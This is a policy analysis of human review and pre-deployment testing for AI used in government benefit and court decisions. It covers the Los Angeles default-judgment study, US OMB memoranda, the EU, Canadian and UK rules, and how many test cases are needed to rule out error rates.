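Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles check up to 30,000 debt-collection cases a year before a judge grants a *default judgment*, a ruling for the plaintiff because the defendant never responded. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each case and must verify more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, trained law students to check 188 of these cases against written guidelines, and the students took an average of 14.1 minutes per case. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over.

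Raising the average review time from 4 to 14.1 minutes for 30,000 cases would take about 5,000 more hours a year, or roughly three more full-time attorneys. That seems cheap, given the researchers' estimate that Los Angeles may issue more than a thousand erroneous judgments of this kind a year. But extra time alone may not be enough, because the students also worked from an explicit checklist, which the court's standard procedure lacks.

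Worledge and colleagues then had 66 law students each review 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Half of them saw recommendations from an AI assistant that quoted the case files and linked each quotation to its page. On the average requirement, these students were about five percentage points more accurate and 26% faster than the others. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they sometimes accepted wrong advice on points that unaided students got right. The assistant helped most where a reviewer had to search many pages for one fact. For example, errors about the balance owed fell by 62%.

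The results also show why a simple count of errors can mislead. Each group completed 204 reviews, of which 11 involved a defect that should have blocked the judgment. The unaided students caught 8 of the 11 but wrongly rejected about 35 sound cases on the same grounds. Their review therefore produced about 38 errors, compared with 11 if they had approved everything. However, a debt collector whose case is wrongly rejected can try again, whereas a wrongly approved judgment can cost someone part of their wages. The unaided review did more good than harm only if approving a bad case is at least four times as harmful as rejecting a good one. The students with the assistant caught 9 defects and wrongly rejected about 17 sound cases, which lowers that ratio to about two. An agency should decide how much worse one kind of error is before it judges its reviewers.

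Reviewers also need to be able to disagree with the system without being penalized. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding the system should not harm the careers of staff whose managers measure how many cases they finish. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting outputs quickly. Their framework judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. This requires overseers to have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They must also have the authority, skill and will to act, and there must still be an action that can prevent the harm. For example, an official reviewing a denial lacks the information if they never see the medical records, and may lack the authority if they need a supervisor's permission to reject the denial.

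In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops recorded these impressions but did not measure how many errors each approach caught.

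### Deciding before seeing the output

A reviewer who forms an opinion before seeing the machine's answer has something to compare with that answer. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues, in which wrong advice from an AI influenced people less if they saw it after making their own judgment. Green cites other experiments in which prompting people to make a preliminary decision improved the combined result of person and AI. Asking reviewers to decide first is one of the measures best supported by experiments, but it's one of the most expensive, because the reviewer has to do the whole job.

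An agency could have examiners decide a fraction of cases on their own before they see the software's output. Suppose they do this for 100 of the 1,000 daily cases, and each takes 30 minutes instead of 10. The extra work comes to 33 hours a day, or almost five more reviewers. The agency would learn how often its examiners and software disagree, and the examiners would keep practicing. Gaube and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI can lose the expertise they need to oversee it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI in software development, recommends regular practice without AI for this reason.

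### Planted errors

An agency usually can't tell whether a reviewer who accepts every output is careless or has had a good batch. It can find out by putting known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes measuring this regularly and comparing each reviewer's override rate with the software's measured error rate. If the software is wrong in 4% of cases, a reviewer who has never changed an output isn't catching its errors.

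Planting errors to test reviewers can add little work. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each case gets through 42 in a seven-hour day, so two planted cases a day add about 5% to the workload. If the reviewer catches 60 of the 120 cases planted over 60 working days, the true catch rate is probably between 41% and 59%. That is precise enough to identify someone who catches almost nothing, but not to compare two reasonably good reviewers.

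The agency has to remove each planted error before it reaches a real claimant. The errors also have to resemble the ones the software makes. For the disability records tool, the agency should plant summaries that leave out a decisive scan, since an invented test result is much easier to spot. Planted errors can't be used to measure how often reviewers reject correct outputs, so the agency should also mix in outputs it knows are correct.

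Reviewers' own impressions are a poor guide to how well they review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote code. They felt confident but missed hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could expose a specific fault.

### Sending the doubtful cases to people

If an agency can't afford to review every case carefully, it can have people review only those where an error seems likely. This works only if the system can identify those cases, which its overall accuracy doesn't show. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 1,000 cases a day and ten minutes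 per review, the first would need about nine reviewers and the second about seven.

Chohlas-Wood simulated this kind of routing for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the food benefits that states administer with federal money. From October 2027, a state whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits will have to pay part of the benefits itself. Many states therefore want experienced staff to check cases before the first payment. Chohlas-Wood compared three ways of choosing what they check:

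- A statistical model ranks cases by their risk of error, and reviewers search the riskiest ones.
- A language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a pay stub.
- Reviewers check the flags first, in order of the case's risk, and then search risky cases that have no flags.

The simulation covered 27 states, counting the District of Columbia, that started at or above the 6% limit. The combined method brought 26 of them below it, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for flags alone. In the states where both the combined method and risk scores alone succeeded, the typical state paid about seven times as much for reviews with risk scores alone as with the combined method.

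Much of that advantage comes from the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumes that checking a flag takes five minutes, that 80% of flags are real errors and that reviewers correct 80% of those, so reviewers correct an error every eight minutes on average. Searching one part of a file is assumed to take ten minutes and have a 50% chance of correcting any error there. If one part in ten contained an error, reviewers would need 200 minutes per correction. Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions, and the combined method still cost less than risk scores alone in most of the states where both worked. But it is still unclear whether AI can find SNAP errors this reliably in real case files. The simulation also doesn't count correct payments that reviewers might wrongly change, or the time applicants might lose answering questions about false flags.

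A flag can't reveal a job that an applicant never mentioned, because nothing in the file points to it. This is one reason flags alone left Massachusetts above the limit in the simulation, and it's why the combined method also searches cases without flags.

*Statement 10* of Australia's technical standard for government AI requires agencies to define, as part of a system's design, when it must pass a case to a person and when a person must take over completely. Agencies must also identify situations in which supervisors might stop paying attention, and design the system to regain their attention. Like M-25-21, the standard leaves the thresholds to the agency.

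### Auditing a random sample

A random audit can find errors that routing misses because the software was confident, since every case has a chance of selection. SNAP already has a demanding version. Each month, states draw a random sample of households that receive benefits, and auditors reexamine the files, interview the households again and collect new information. They can discover an unreported job that no reviewer could have found in the file. The sample contains only households that receive benefits, so finding wrongful denials requires a separate sample of denied cases.

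Auditing 20 cases a day at an hour each would take three people. After a month, the agency would have 400 audited cases, enough to distinguish an error rate of 4% from one of 10%. If the auditors also examine cases where a reviewer changed the output, they can estimate the false override rate, which planted errors don't measure.

Audits help claimants most if the agency then changes the system. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban give the example of software that regularly underestimates how much home care people with cerebral palsy need. They recommend that senior staff correct the software instead of expecting frontline staff to adjust every case. They also recommend tracking overrides and investigating any sudden drop in the rate, which may mean that reviewers have given up.

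### The dispute over whether agencies can afford it

In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". Federal agencies had lost a net of nearly 265,000 workers since January 2025, according to FedScoop's *Nuclear agency’s top IT official says AI gains will lead to workforce cuts*, published earlier in 2026. Rojas wants AI agents with minimal privileges to do the work and report back to people, with continuous monitoring of the networks the agents use. He was talking about IT tools, not decisions about food benefits.

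At the same event, Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, defended keeping a human in the loop. He argued that AI poses a real security threat and that whoever hands over a dangerous tool is still responsible for the consequences (Will, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, 2026).

Officials elsewhere in the government are also divided. Ankur Saini, a technology leader at the Transportation Department, said in the spring that "your human will always be your limiting factor", according to FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*. One of the units Saini works for does about 500,000 inspections a year in an industry with around 7 million drivers. Saini wants AI agents to take over low-risk steps, such as asking a trucking company for documents. Officials at the Energy Department and the Medicare agency said they would never remove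 people from the process entirely.

Rojas is right that people can't approve everything an agent does. If an agent took 50,000 small actions a day, reviewing each for 30 seconds would take about 60 reviewers, and such short reviews would catch few errors. But an agency short of staff can still audit a sample, route risky actions to people and restrict what the agent may do. Phogat's concern about responsibility also doesn't require a person to approve every action, as long as someone has the power to stop the agent. The staffing argument is much weaker when a system denies someone a benefit. An agency that lacks the staff to check denials can keep the system from issuing them, and the applicant didn't cause the shortage.

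### Evidence first, then public approval

Green's call for evidence that human review works is part of a larger proposal called *institutional oversight*. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in a written report, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the report.

The report would first have to show that the use is acceptable at all. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police, no matter how accurate the software is or how careful the reviewers are. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could mostly decide alone where the rules leave little discretion, and Green warns that too much human involvement there might make decisions worse. People should decide without the algorithm if the decision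 requires a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In the remaining cases, they should use it only if experiments show that it helps them.

Green proposes running those experiments with laypeople first, because they are quick to recruit, and then with the officials who would use the tool. The agency would also need a plan to keep monitoring how officials use the tool. In 2022, Green found no policy that required agencies to test people and software together before deployment.

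Green gives no cost figures, but the Los Angeles experiment allows a rough estimate. The 66 participants spent four hours each, and establishing the correct answers for the 188 cases took about 130 more hours because three people checked each case. At $40 an hour, that comes to about $16,000, less than the cost of three days of the ten-minute review. Running such a trial for all 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 federal inventory would cost about $7 million. The real cost would be higher because this estimate leaves out the time spent designing the trials and writing the guidelines, but even ten times as much would be small compared with the cost of years of review that doesn't work.

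In a trial with only 11 major defects in each group, though, the difference between catching 8 and catching 9 could easily be chance, so an agency would need more cases or planted errors. It would also need to know the correct answers, which is harder for disability claims, where examiners often disagree, than for checking whether a debt is too old.

Public approval would require less money but more time. Green's model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology. Federal and state agencies would publish their proposals, accept comments and respond to them, as they do for new regulations, a process that can take a year or more. A year's delay protects people from a bad tool, but if the Los Angeles assistant works as well in court as it did in the experiment, the delay would also let through some erroneous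 judgments that the assistant could have prevented.

Software also changes too quickly for a public process to cover every version, and a new version may change how reviewers behave. An agency could seek approval once for a kind of use, such as recommending denials of disability claims, and repeat only the experiment when the software changes. Because the public would have no vote on each new version, the agency should publish the results of each repeated experiment and seek approval again if reviewers start to catch fewer errors.

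## What testing do the rules require before deployment?

Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memo M-25-21 requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before they use it. The memo covers that duty in two sentences and doesn't specify how well a system has to perform.

### What M-25-21 asks for

Agencies "must develop pre-deployment testing" to measure how a system performs on its intended task before it affects real cases. They must also prepare plans to reduce risks. Both must "reflect expected real-world outcomes" and identify the expected benefits.

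An agency could read "real-world outcomes" in two ways. For the records tool in the disability case, it could check whether the summaries match the files, or whether examiners who use the summaries decide claims correctly. Checking the decisions fits the wording better, because the decision is what affects the claimant. But the testing clause doesn't mention the people who will use the system, so an agency that tests only the summaries can probably argue that it complied.

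If the agency can't see a system's code, model or data, it must find another way to test the system. For example, OMB says the agency can send queries to the AI service and look at the answers, or give test data to the vendor and get results back. The second method depends on what the vendor reports, while querying lets the agency see every answer itself.

The impact assessment, which the agency must finish before deployment, comes closest to a pass mark. It has to compare the expected benefit with "existing agency processes". If examiners overlook decisive evidence in 3% of files when working alone and in 5% when using the tool, an honest comparison would show the increase. But OMB accepts "specific metrics or qualitative analysis", and lower costs or a better customer experience also count as benefits. An agency could therefore record that the tool saves time and never measure its accuracy.

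An official then signs to accept the risk. OMB wants this done at the "lowest appropriate level" and encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for the program's results. That person knows the work well but may also be the one who most wants to deploy the tool.

### What the 2024 memorandum asked for

In M-24-10, OMB used the same sentence about systems an agency can't inspect, but otherwise wrote more about testing and expected the agency to prove the system was ready.

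| | M-24-10 (2024, rescinded) | M-25-21 (2025, in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Test conditions | Should match real use "as closely as possible" | Must reflect expected real-world outcomes |
| Evidence of benefit | Test results should demonstrate it | Metrics or qualitative analysis |
| When to give up the system | If tests don't show benefits and sufficiently reduced risks, the agency "should not use the AI" | If proper risk mitigation isn't possible, the agency "must cease" using the AI |
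| Independent reviewer's task | Ensure that the system works and that its benefits outweigh its risks | Identify concerns or gaps |
| Repeat testing | At least once a year and after significant modifications | On a schedule the agency sets |

The 2024 version also required tests to cover components that rely on the AI, and testers were supposed to consider feedback from the staff who operate it. The impact assessment was supposed to examine how human users might cause the system to fail. In 2022, Green had found no policy that required agencies to test people and software together, and the 2024 version came close to doing so.

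M-24-10 called for "adequate testing" without defining "adequate", and it said only that agencies "should" give up an unproven system. M-25-21 uses a stronger verb, "must cease". But under M-24-10, an agency with no convincing results was supposed to leave the system off. Under M-25-21, such an agency can go ahead unless someone concludes that the system's risks are out of control, and weak tests make that conclusion less likely.

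### No error rate, sample size or passing score

Neither OMB memorandum sets a maximum error rate, a minimum number of test cases or a passing score. The 2025 memorandum requires agencies to have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that isn't "performing at an appropriate level", and each agency decides what that level is.

Suppose two agencies buy the same tool for drafting benefit denials. One runs it on 30 files, and a manager finds the letters clear. The other runs it on 1,000 old claims, including many that judges later reversed, and has examiners compare each draft with the original records. Both have done pre-deployment testing, and both can give the same answer when OMB asks by multiple choice in the annual inventory, "Has pre-deployment testing been conducted for this AI use case?" OMB also asks agencies to describe the data they used to train or evaluate the model, so a careful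 reader of the inventory might learn what an agency tested its tool on. But OMB does not ask how the tool performed.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which had convened a panel of experts on AI and privacy, found a related gap in March 2026. According to Collins (2026), in *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*, GAO concluded that OMB hadn't clearly explained how agencies should evaluate and audit AI that handles sensitive information. GAO recommended more guidance, including on performance metrics. Its findings cover privacy, not accuracy in general, but they are relevant to AI that handles medical files and benefit claims, which contain a lot of sensitive information.

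### Deciding beforehand what counts as a pass

The EU AI Act has the most precise testing duty of these rules. The current text of Article 9, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires suppliers to test high-risk systems before putting them on the market or into service, "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. A metric is what the supplier measures, such as the share of files from which a tool drops a decisive document. A probabilistic threshold could be a 1% limit on that share, together with how sure the supplier must be that the true share is below it.

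The EU doesn't have an official pass mark either, because the supplier picks the numbers, but the Act requires the supplier to pick them before testing. Suppose a tool drops a decisive document from 15 of 500 test files, or 3%. If nobody has set a limit, a team with a launch date can decide that 3% is good enough. If the team wrote down a limit of 1% in advance, it has to fix the tool or leave a record of having changed the limit.

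Article 9 is binding law, but it won't apply to uses such as benefits until December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists a later deadline, August 2030, for systems meant for public authorities that are already on the market. Suppliers also lack detailed instructions. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline for technical standards. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page describes such standards as voluntary "but decisive for legal certainty", because they show companies what they have to do and authorities what to check.

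Canada's directive, which is also binding, has put more weight on the data. The 2021 version required departments, before launching a system, to develop processes for testing its data for "unintended data biases" and other factors that could make results unfair. A system can pass that test and still be wrong too often. Amendments in June 2025 were meant to "enhance testing and monitoring", according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

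British civil servants have the fullest testing instructions, but they are not binding. Mibin Boban of the Government Digital Service wrote *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (2025) with testers from several departments, and calls the framework "not a checklist or a rigid standard". Teams should still write down target values when planning, including the maximum acceptable error rate, and later compare the test results with them. Testing ends with a report that recommends going ahead, going ahead with conditions, or doing more work. Before launch, teams should also check that staff can override the system, and should measure how long it takes to shut down.

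The British framework covers systems that only follow written rules, while OMB excludes such systems from M-25-21. Boban's example is a benefit for people with an income below £20,000 and savings below £5,000. Testers should try someone who meets both conditions, someone who fails one, someone who fails both, and someone with an income of exactly £20,000. A test like that takes an afternoon and could catch a mistake that would otherwise affect everyone at the limit.

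Australia's technical standard requires the design to state when the system must hand a case to a person, so testers can give the system such cases and check whether it hands them over.

### Who checks the tests

Under M-25-21, someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review the impact assessment and identify "any potential concerns or gaps". The agency has to record the comments and show them to the official who accepts the risk. The reviewer can't block the system, and the official doesn't have to answer the comments. Under M-24-10, the review had to be part of a formal release process, such as the security authorization that federal software needs before launch, so a negative review was harder to ignore.

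The independence test is also weak when an agency buys a system, because the vendor's engineers developed it. On a literal reading, almost anyone in the agency is then independent, including the manager who chose the vendor. An agency can avoid this by picking a reviewer from an office that neither bought the system nor will use it. The 2024 rules similarly required officials who were not directly involved in developing or operating the system to oversee its yearly reviews.

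In Canada, departments must have experts review any system at Level II or above and publish the full review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into production, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The department chooses the reviewers, so it may prefer friendly ones. But if the published review or summary is critical, a claimant's lawyer or a journalist can ask why the department launched the system anyway. M-25-21 doesn't require agencies to publish the reviewer's comments, so an agency can comply without the public ever seeing a critical review.

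Boban's framework suggests external audits, but only as a possibility, for systems that could endanger lives or decide someone's legal rights. An outside auditor costs money and needs access to personal data, but has no stake in the launch date.

### When the agency buys the system

A vendor that sells an agency an AI service usually keeps the model on its own computers. It may refuse to explain how the model works, may be the only one able to run certain tests, and can replace the model later. The agency is still responsible to the public for making sure the system is tested, so the contract has to require the vendor to provide what the agency needs.

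An agency's contract with a vendor can make testing harder. Commenting on OMB's earlier plans for buying AI, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) cited advice that lawyers with relevant expertise should review AI contracts, because vendors' standard intellectual property clauses can affect an agency's ability to test a system and explain its results.

OMB's rules on buying AI came out on the same day as M-25-21. Under OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, agencies must test competing products before they choose one, "to the greatest extent practicable". That's a good time to ask for access, since vendors still want the contract. The contract must then do several things, where applicable:

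- let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter
- give the agency the access and time it needs for its own tests
- describe the vendor's testing procedures
- leave the agency free to share the vendor's methods and results internally
- ensure compliance with the minimum practices for high-impact uses

The agency must run its own evaluations on data it has defined. That data should resemble real cases as closely as possible, and the vendor shouldn't have access to it. A vendor that knows the test cases can train its model on them, and the model will then do better on the test than on real cases.

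The two OMB memoranda are hard to reconcile on whether vendors may see test data. M-25-21 lists giving the data to the vendor as an acceptable testing method, while M-25-22 tells agencies to keep such data away from the vendor. M-25-22 does allow the vendor to run the tests "when most appropriate", if the agency monitors them closely and, where practicable, gets results detailed enough to verify or reproduce. An agency that can't avoid exposing its test cases to the vendor can use each set once and treat it as known to the vendor afterward. Even test queries pass through the vendor's computers, but contracts must bar vendors from using nonpublic agency data to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent.

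M-25-22 applies only to contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and to older contracts that the agency renews or extends. It also excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that suggests text. If staff used such a feature for a high-impact task, the agency would probably have to test it under M-25-21 without the contract rights that make testing easier.

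A December 2025 memorandum on buying language models also requires agencies to ask vendors for documents such as system and data cards, which describe a model and the data behind it. *White House AI Action Plan* (Edwards, 2026) reports that agencies should avoid requiring vendors to disclose model weights, the numbers that determine what a model does. An agency can still measure errors without the weights by sending 1,000 old claims through the service and counting the mistakes. Vendor documents can't replace that count, because a model's general test results don't show how often it overlooks a heart scan in a disability file.

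In the same memorandum, OMB also wanted agencies to have a process by March 11, 2026 for users to report outputs that violate its "Unbiased AI Principles". One of those principles is truth-seeking, so an agency could turn reported factual errors into new test cases. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### Testing again after a change

A test covers one version of a system in one setting. M-25-21 calls a change to the software or its use a "significant modification" if it alters the AI's impact so much that earlier evaluations, training or documentation become misleading. If an agency tested the records tool on heart disease claims and then gave it to examiners who handle mental illness claims, the change would probably qualify even though the software was the same.

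The definition is hard to apply to software updates, because an agency often can't tell whether an update has made the old test misleading until it tests again. M-25-21 also has no fixed retesting rule. The impact assessment must describe how the agency will reassess the system after significant modifications, and the agency's monitoring must be designed to detect changes in the system. The only deadline in OMB's table tied to significant modifications is for reports to OMB about waivers and determinations, not for new tests.

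Other governments use different triggers. In an earlier version of its directive, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat told departments to review the impact assessment on a schedule and when a system's functionality or scope changes. If a vendor swapped in a new model that did the same job with more errors, a department might think that neither had changed. Canada uses a broader trigger for systems from before April 2020, which the directive didn't originally cover. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, departments must treat such a system as new once they change it in a way that could affect the decision. The simplest advice to follow is Boban's recommendation to retest whenever the model changes, including after a new release or new training data.

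Testing each new version doesn't have to take much work. Suppose an agency keeps 1,000 old claims with known answers and runs each new version on all of them. If the new version's results differ from the old one's on 60 claims, an examiner can check those in 30 hours, at half an hour each. The agency needs to replace some of the claims from time to time, because medical evidence changes and the vendor may learn what the test contains.

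But the agency has to know that a new version is coming. M-25-22 only encourages agencies to require vendors to meet performance standards before deploying a new version, or to return to the old one if the new one falls short. Under the same memo, agencies "should consider" requiring advance notice of new features. Without such terms, a vendor could replace the model overnight and examiners would be using an untested system the next morning. A right to return to the old version helps only if the vendor still runs it, so the contract should state how long the vendor must keep it running.

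### Should OMB set the standard?

One argument for letting agencies set the standard is that their uses of AI differ so much that a single maximum error rate would be too strict for some and too lax for others. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes both diagnosing patients and translating interviews. A 2% error rate might be fine for software that moves likely approvals forward in a queue but intolerable for software that stops payments.

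Fixed pass marks also go out of date. A mark that was demanding for the language models of 2023 would be easy for those of 2026. Agencies might also stop looking for errors once a system had passed. A fixed mark can also keep a worse process in place. If staff make mistakes in 10% of cases, a tool makes them in 6%, and the rule allows 5%, the agency can't switch to the tool even though it makes fewer mistakes.

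But if a rule doesn't say what a test must include, any test can satisfy it. The test with 30 files and a manager who liked the letters would be enough. Auditors can show that a test is missing, as the inspector general did when it found no records of data quality tests for four of five IRS systems, but they have little basis for calling a test too weak. Claimants can't use M-25-21 to challenge a weak test, because it gives them no enforceable rights. The official who decides whether the test was good enough may be under pressure to launch.

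Most of the argument for flexibility is about who should choose the limit, so it doesn't justify letting an agency set no limit or choose one after seeing the results. OMB could require each agency to set its own limit before testing, explain the choice, and report the test result alongside the limit in the inventory. Agencies would need such a limit anyway to write the performance standards that M-25-22 encourages for new versions.

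An agency might respond by choosing a limit that any system would pass. But if it had to write down a limit of, say, 10% for wrongful denials, a reviewer, an inspector general or a member of Congress could at least question it and ask how it compares with the staff's record. General-purpose AI raises a stronger objection, because no single error rate describes an assistant that an examiner might use to summarize files, translate letters, explain regulations and draft decisions. The agency would need a limit for each task that affects claimants, and would have to tell staff not to use the assistant for other tasks until someone had tested it on them.

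## How much testing is enough?

An agency has tested a system enough when the results rule out an unacceptable error rate, at a stated level of confidence, on cases like those the system will handle. The agency has to choose the error rate it won't accept, such as one wrongful refusal per 1,000 claims, and how much risk it will run that a bad system passes by luck. The usual choice for that risk is 5%, which statisticians call 95% confidence. The agency also needs test cases that resemble the future workload. If a vendor reports only that a tool was 98% accurate in testing, the agency can't tell how many cases the vendor used or whether they looked like its own.

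### What a test without errors proves

Take a records tool that drops a decisive document from a share p of files. It handles one file properly with probability 1 − p, and n files in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that could plausibly hide behind a clean test, set that probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

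p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If the true error rate were above 3/n, a test of n cases would find no errors less than 5% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications, for samples of more than 30 patients. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of a hospital that moves 100 low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds and sees no cardiac arrests. The true risk could still be as high as 3%. *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events* (Iwasaki and Yoshida, 2005) explains the rule as meaning that, after n cases without an event, three events in another n cases would be quite possible.

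An agency that tests its records tool on 100 old claims and finds no errors has ruled out only error rates above about 3%. At 2.2 million disability claims a year, a 3% error rate would affect 66,000 files. To show fewer than one wrongful refusal per 1,000, the agency needs about 3,000 cases without an error. That number depends on the error limit, so it is the same for a program with 50,000 claims as for one with 2 million. But if the limit refers to people who qualify, only their files count. If a third of applicants qualify, finding 3,000 of them takes about 9,000 files.

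A clean test is a hard standard even for a good system. Suppose the true rate is 0.5 per 1,000, half of what the agency would accept. The system still has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error. The agency can be fairer to good systems by testing more cases and allowing a few errors:

| Errors allowed | Cases needed to show fewer than 1 error per 1,000 | Chance that a system with 0.5 errors per 1,000 passes |
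|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 31% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% |

The agency has to pick a row before it starts testing. A team that keeps adding cases until the numbers look good will eventually pass a system that should have failed. A team that finds one error in 3,000 cases, fixes it and reruns the same cases has shown only that it fixed that error, so it needs to test the system on 3,000 new cases.

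### Groups that a random sample misses

Suppose 2% of applicants need an interpreter. A random sample of 3,000 claims would include about 60 of them, and finding no errors in those 60 would rule out only error rates above 5%. A random sample would need about 150,000 claims to include 3,000 of these applicants. The agency should instead sample the two groups separately, for example 3,000 claims from applicants who need an interpreter and 3,000 from everyone else.

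The agency then has to weight the results by each group's share of applicants. If the tool fails in 3% of the interpreter cases and 0.5% of the others, the plain average across the 6,000 files is 1.75%. The true overall rate is 0.55%, because the interpreter group makes up only 2% of applicants. An agency that reported only the 0.55% would hide that the tool fails six times as often in interpreter cases as in the others.

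In 2024 the UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, piloted a tool that uses a language model to summarize asylum interviews. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that staff logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Outcomes for the most common nationality did not differ significantly with and without the tool, but there were too few cases to test for differences across all the characteristics that matter. Where an agency can't find enough files from a group, it can accept a looser limit for that group and say so, or not use the tool for that group's claims.

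Testing for bias also requires choosing which errors to compare. Amsterdam tried for years to build a fair model, Smart Check, for picking out welfare applications to investigate. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, found that the original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, which looks like bias against foreigners. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch, which looks like bias against the Dutch. When groups differ in how often their applications really contain problems, a model can't be equal on every such measure, and improving one makes another worse. The city chose to equalize the share of each group that the model wrongly flags, because an unjustified investigation can be traumatic.

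### Cases like the real ones

The rule of three assumes that the test cases are a random sample of future cases. Smart Check shows what can go wrong when they aren't. The city trained the model on past investigations, more than half of which had been warranted, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of all applicants.

Suppose a model flags 80% of problem applications and 30% of sound ones. In a test set of 1,000 applications, half of them problems, it flags 400 correctly and 150 wrongly, so 73% of its flags are right. If the same model screens 1,000 ordinary applications, 70 of them problems, it flags 56 correctly and 279 wrongly, so only 17% of its flags are right.

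*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is how well a model does on one fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators often confuse the two. An agency needs to know generalized accuracy because its future claimants aren't in the test set, and the margin of error for that measure is wider. NIST tested 22 language models and found pairs that differed significantly on the fixed set but not in the wider population. An agency that chose between two vendors on such a result might be paying for a difference that came only from which questions were in the test.

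NIST also separates the variation between questions from the variation when a model answers the same question repeatedly. The models it tested averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on spotting logical fallacies, but they were more consistent from one attempt to the next on the tables. An agency can use repeated runs to check whether two people with identical files could get different results. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reconstructed the instructions behind the British tool and ran it a hundred times to show how its output changes. But repetition doesn't add cases. If an agency runs 300 files ten times each without an error, the rule of three still applies to the 300 files, not the 3,000 outputs.

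Agencies also spoil their test cases by using them to improve the system. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the EU, calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the cases to adjust the instructions and settings and keeping 20–30% for the final test. An agency with 1,000 old claims would then have 200 to 300 for the final test, and even if the system made no errors on them, the agency could rule out only error rates above 1% to 1.5%. The guidance adds that the number of cases matters more than the percentage split. An agency should therefore set aside as many claims as its error limit requires and use the rest to adjust the system.

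### Better than the officials?

Instead of a fixed limit, an agency may want to show that the system makes fewer mistakes than its staff do now. Suppose staff get 5% of cases wrong and the agency hopes the system will get 4% wrong. It sends some cases through the old process and others through the new one. The number it needs in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

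where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. With 5% and 4%, the formula gives about 6,700 cases in each arm. Because the gap is squared, small improvements are expensive to prove. A fall from 5% to 2.5% would take only about 900 cases per arm.

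The agency can often save most of this work by giving the same files to both the staff and the system. Suppose both get the same 3% of files wrong, the staff alone get another 2% wrong, and the system alone gets another 1% wrong. Only the files that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison, and a test of about 2,400 files is enough, instead of 13,400 split between two separate groups.

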